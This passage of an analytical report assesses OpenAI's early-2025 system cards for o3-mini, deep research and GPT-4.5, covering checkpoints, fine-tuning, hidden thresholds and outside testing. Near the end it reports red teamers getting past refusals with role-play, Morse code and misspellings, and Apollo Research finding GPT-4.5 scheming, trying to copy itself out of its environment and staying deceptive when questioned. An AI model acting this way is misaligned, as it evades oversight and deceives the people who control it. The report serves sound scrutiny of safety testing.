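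The critics soon partly corrected themselves, saying that the practice was older than they had thought and that Pro was probably not a separate model. OpenAI had already referred users to the o3 card when it launched o3-pro in June 2025, because the two products "use the same underlying model". Its excuse for GPT-4.1 was that the model was too weak to need a card, whereas a Pro version is the strongest product in its family.

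OpenAI came closest to replying the following month, in the GPT-5.5 system card. It explained that the Pro version is the ordinary model run with more parallel computing power while it works on an answer. OpenAI therefore generally treats the ordinary version's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's. It tests Pro separately where it judges that running the model this way could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed.

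The reasoning is sound if tests on the ordinary version already bring out the most the model can do, because the Pro setting then gives users nothing the testers haven't seen. But OpenAI's results show how hard this is to guarantee, since o3-mini scored far higher on SWE-bench Verified with better tools. In the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI warned that longer runs or different scaffolding could draw out behaviour that its tests had missed, and a Pro mode is close to what that warning describes. The difference matters most when a model is just under a risk threshold, because a modest gain from extra computing could push it over. Testing Pro separately in those cases would solve most of the problem, though OpenAI decides which cases they are.

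## Whether the system cards were complete

Each of the three cards is more than 30 pages long, and OpenAI described most of its tests in enough detail for a specialist to see what it did. The gaps are mostly in how hard OpenAI tried to bring out each model's full capabilities and how it turned the scores into ratings.

| | o3-mini | Deep research | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version in OpenAI's Preparedness tests | Launched version, except two persuasion studies and the 61% SWE-bench run | Launched version | Earlier checkpoints, then the launched version |
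| Methods OpenAI named for bringing out abilities | Custom training, scaffolding, prompting | Scaffolding, prompting | Scaffolding, prompting |
| Results for a version fine-tuned for misuse | None | None | None |
| Numerical cutoffs for the ratings | None | None | None |
| New human red teaming | Yes | Yes | No |
| Section on METR or Apollo Research | No | No | Both |

### Earlier checkpoints

A model keeps changing until shortly before launch, so companies often start their slower tests on a checkpoint, a version saved earlier in training. OpenAI used a "near-final" checkpoint of o3-mini for two persuasion studies with human raters and for red teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful output from a model. OpenAI said the launched version had the same base model with small improvements from later training, and judged that the results still applied.

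Relying on tests of an earlier version is reasonable for the persuasion studies, since a little extra tuning is unlikely to make a model much more persuasive. It is less reasonable for red teaming, because late training can change what a model refuses. OpenAI did run its automated refusal and jailbreak tests on the launched version, which partly makes up for this.

OpenAI also made a mistake in describing which version of o3-mini it had tested. It listed the red teaming and the two persuasion studies as exceptions and wrote, "All other evaluations are on the final model." But 26 pages later it reported that the 61% score on SWE-bench Verified came from a non-final checkpoint. That score raised o3-mini's autonomy rating to Medium, so the statement was wrong about the test that mattered most to the rating. The error probably didn't affect the rating, because OpenAI had already chosen the more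 cautious level.

Critics were watching for mismatches like this because in December 2024 OpenAI ran o1's outside red teaming and Preparedness tests on a near-final checkpoint and then released a later version. The o3-mini launch was an improvement because most of the Preparedness tests used the launched version. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI tested checkpoints throughout training and then repeated its automated tests on the launched model.

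The complaint resurfaced in April 2025 in a Financial Times article by Cristina Criddle, which Bernie Goldbach reproduced in *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (2025). A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the newspaper it was "bad practice to release a model which is different from the one you evaluated". OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it launched. This is plausible for o3-mini, but OpenAI did not publish even a few side-by-side scores for the two versions, which would have let readers check.

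### Fine-tuning and the worst case

In the beta framework, OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies underestimate their models' risks without such tests. A company might, for example, train a version to design new bioweapons to see how capable it could become. Adler praised OpenAI as the only company to have promised such testing, but found limited evidence that it was keeping the promise.

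The system cards support that criticism. OpenAI listed "custom model training" among the methods it used on o3-mini, but the only result it labelled as fine-tuned was for GPT-4o, an older model. In a test of whether models can operate biology tools and order DNA, the fine-tuned GPT-4o succeeded 10% of the time on one task and never on the other two. In the deep research card, OpenAI repeated its aim of testing the "worst known case" with methods including custom training, but named only scaffolding and prompting when describing its actual runs. It named the same two methods for GPT-4.5.

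"Custom model training" could also mean something weaker than what OpenAI had promised. OpenAI trains its pre-mitigation models to comply with unsafe requests, which is a kind of custom training but doesn't teach them anything new about viruses. It is unclear from the card whether OpenAI trained a version of o3-mini for a specific misuse and left out the results, or was referring only to the training against refusals.

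Some scores also suggest that the pre-mitigation models weren't always the most capable versions OpenAI had. On open-ended questions about laboratory procedures, o3-mini scored 18% before mitigation and 23% after, a gap of about five questions that could be chance. GPT-4.5's gap on the resource-acquisition tasks is harder to dismiss. It scored 25% before mitigation and 40% after, and safety training shouldn't make a model better at setting up a server. OpenAI did publish both sets of scores.

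OpenAI did go somewhat beyond standard prompting. When it tested deep research without safeguards or browsing, it adjusted the settings and available tools by hand to improve results on hacking challenges and SWE-bench Verified. It also warned in all three cards that its results were a lower bound and that further fine-tuning could bring out more capability.

The Financial Times article made two separate complaints, and they concern different models:

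- **Fine-tuning.** OpenAI had fine-tuned only an older, less capable model and had never reported how newer ones "like o1 and o3-mini" would score. The article does not name deep research or GPT-4.5, but their cards have the same gap. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* also pointed out that the o3-mini card has a fine-tuned result only for GPT-4o.
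- **Testing time.** Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI released in April under the revised framework. GPT-4's testers had six months, and one of them said some dangerous capabilities came to light only after two.

The article also said that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to test OpenAI's latest models. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) repeated this broader claim. The claim may well apply to GPT-4.5, which METR had for a week, but the article gives no testing time for any of the three launches.

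OpenAI responded that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened its testing. It said there was no agreed method for fine-tuning, but that its own methods were the best it could do and its reports were transparent about them. People familiar with such tests told the paper that the tests are expensive because they require outside experts, specially built datasets, engineers' time and computing power.

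OpenAI made the promise in 2023 without an agreed method and, although the cost is real, could have said publicly that the promise had proved impractical. The claim of transparency is the weakest part of the reply, since a reader of the o3-mini card can't tell which results, if any, came from custom training. Adler told the Financial Times that if OpenAI was not following through, "the public deserves to know".

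A better defence is that ordinary ChatGPT users can't retrain a model that stays on OpenAI's servers, so testing a version fine-tuned for misuse overstates what they could do with it. But someone who stole the model could retrain it, and OpenAI uses pre-mitigation scores partly to decide how well to protect a model from theft. A commenter on Adler's essay added that the most capable version of a model usually doesn't exist yet at release, because people keep building better scaffolds for it. That is a reason to leave a margin below each threshold, whether or not the company fine-tunes.

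The missing tests matter most for deep research. OpenAI thought its models were "on the cusp" of a High rating for biological threats, so even a modest gain from specialised training might have changed the decision. GPT-4.5 solved 2% of the professional hacking challenges, so fine-tuning would have had to improve its performance enormously to produce a High rating for cybersecurity.

OpenAI showed that it could run this kind of test later in 2025, when it studied whether a malicious actor could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High. The need was greater for this model because OpenAI planned to publish its weights, and anyone can retrain a model once its weights are public. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, within a scope limited by OpenAI to changes it could make in 14 business days. But in April OpenAI had already dropped the explicit promise for models that stay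 on its own servers. Adler wrote at the time that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Fortune, 2025).

### Missing thresholds

OpenAI wrote that deep research's hacking scores met its "medium indicator threshold" but not the High one, and it gave no number for either threshold. In the deep research and GPT-4.5 cards, it said it had compared these scores with "the thresholds established by the Preparedness Framework", but the framework has no cutoff scores.

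The published results give only a range for the Medium threshold. OpenAI didn't count the high-school challenges towards the rating, so if it used simple cutoffs, the threshold lies between o3-mini's 21% on the two harder levels and the 55% and 47% that deep research scored on them without browsing. A future model that solved 35% could be above or below it.

The High threshold must be very demanding, because deep research stayed below it even when browsing raised its collegiate score to 91%. Outside experts might reasonably have asked whether the threshold was too high, but they would have needed to know where it was set to judge that.

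OpenAI reported that o3-mini without safeguards had achieved "either 2x GPT-4o pass rate or >20% pass rate" on four steps in creating a biological threat. This looks like a threshold, but a reader can't tell what it was for. It could have been the test for Medium, although GPT-4.5 seems to have missed it on at least one step, where it scored 0%, and still got a Medium rating, or the test for High, although o3-mini passed on all four steps and didn't get a High rating. Both are possible because the Safety Advisory Group weighs several tests together.

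Without the thresholds, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI set them before it saw the results, whether it changed them between launches, or how close a model came to the next level. They also can't tell when the Safety Advisory Group departed from the indicators. The group is supposed to use judgement, so departures are not wrong in themselves, but they are the decisions that most need explaining.

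OpenAI has good reasons to keep the test questions private. Some cover steps in making a biological weapon, and publishing the answers could help someone build one. Publication can also ruin a test. Deep Research, for example, found solutions to hacking challenges online.

These reasons don't apply to the cutoffs. A statement such as "Medium begins at 40% of collegiate challenges" would reveal no answers and would give an attacker little information beyond the scores OpenAI already publishes. Keeping the cutoffs secret also doesn't remove OpenAI's incentive to keep its scores just below them, because OpenAI knows what they are. It does make it harder for anyone else to notice if that happens.

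OpenAI was more open about the weaknesses of its tests, including two that readers would have had trouble discovering for themselves. It measured how much browsing had inflated deep research's hacking scores and, for most of the other tests in that card, said whether questions or answers were online. It also explained that its confidence intervals could be too narrow, because they reflect how much a model's answers vary between attempts but not how much the result depends on the choice of questions.

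OpenAI also published many results both with and without safeguards. The research organisation FAR.AI argued in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should report both, because results with safeguards show whether the safeguards work and results without them show what happens if they fail. It described OpenAI's o1 evaluations as the most transparent of any company it examined, and OpenAI largely continued to report both in the three system cards of early 2025.

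### Testing by outsiders

OpenAI had outside red teamers compare anonymous answers from o3-mini, o1 and GPT-4o. They found o3-mini about as safe as o1 and clearly safer than GPT-4o. The security company Gray Swan put the near-final o3-mini checkpoint in a public arena where anyone could try to break it. Attacks there succeeded 3.6% of the time against o3-mini and 1.9% against o1. Publishing only the red teamers' comparison would have given too favourable a picture of o3-mini.

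Deep research's red teamers got around some refusals with role-play, Morse code and deliberate misspellings. One used the product to find the social media channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. Biosecurity experts from Signature Science, a consultancy, tested whether the version without safeguards could come up with new biological threats. They found it meaningfully better than o1 at this, but none of the 31 scenarios they analysed reached High, and the model never produced an idea that was both new and technically feasible.

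OpenAI commissioned no new human red teaming for GPT-4.5. It reused difficult prompts that red teamers had written for o3-mini and deep research, on the grounds that models still did badly on them. GPT-4.5 gave safe answers to 51% of the o3-mini prompts and 46% of the deep research prompts, slightly better than GPT-4o on both.

Reusing prompts saves work and makes models easy to compare, but it probably makes the new model look safer than it is. o3-mini gave safe answers to only 26% of the prompts from its own red-teaming campaign, the lowest score of any model tested. OpenAI said it expected this because red teamers had written the prompts to break o3-mini. By the same reasoning, GPT-4.5 would probably have scored below 51% on prompts written to break it. Old prompts are also unlikely to expose weaknesses specific to a new model, such as any that came with the emotional intelligence OpenAI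 was advertising as new in GPT-4.5.

The GPT-4.5 card does include two kinds of outside testing that the other cards lack. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, tested the model for scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a goal against the wishes of the people in charge. Apollo told the model to pursue a goal at all costs and put it in six situations where scheming was the best way to succeed. GPT-4.5 schemed in three of them and o1 in all six. In one situation, after extra encouragement to be creative and proactive, GPT-4.5 tried to copy itself out of its environment in 2% of runs, and it stayed deceptive when questioned afterwards. Apollo concluded that GPT-4.5 posed less risk of scheming than o1.

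METR had access to an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for seven days and saw some of OpenAI's internal results. It estimated a time horizon of around 30 minutes, meaning that GPT-4.5 could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR used a scaffold designed for o1, so one better suited to GPT-4.5 might have produced a higher estimate.

METR warned that capability tests on a fully trained model support only "limited safety assurances". It suggested testing during development, checking whether a model was deliberately underperforming, and allowing for abilities the tests had failed to bring out. More days of testing before launch would not have addressed this concern. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), published a month earlier, had recommended earlier testing and better forecasting over more pre-deployment testing, because a model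 can cause harm while a company is using it only internally.

A week was also not unusual. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR did most of its work on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month, in one week.

More strangely, OpenAI's cards report testing by METR and Apollo only for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI rated Low for autonomy. It rated o3-mini and deep research Medium, and deep research was the most capable agent of the three. METR's *Evaluation reports* also lists GPT-4.5 but neither of the others. This did not break the framework's rules, but the testing would have been more useful on deep research, for which OpenAI's case against a High autonomy rating was weakest.

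METR's access has since improved. METR (2026) reported that for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint, a version without safeguards and the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal teams still had to approve METR's post before publication.
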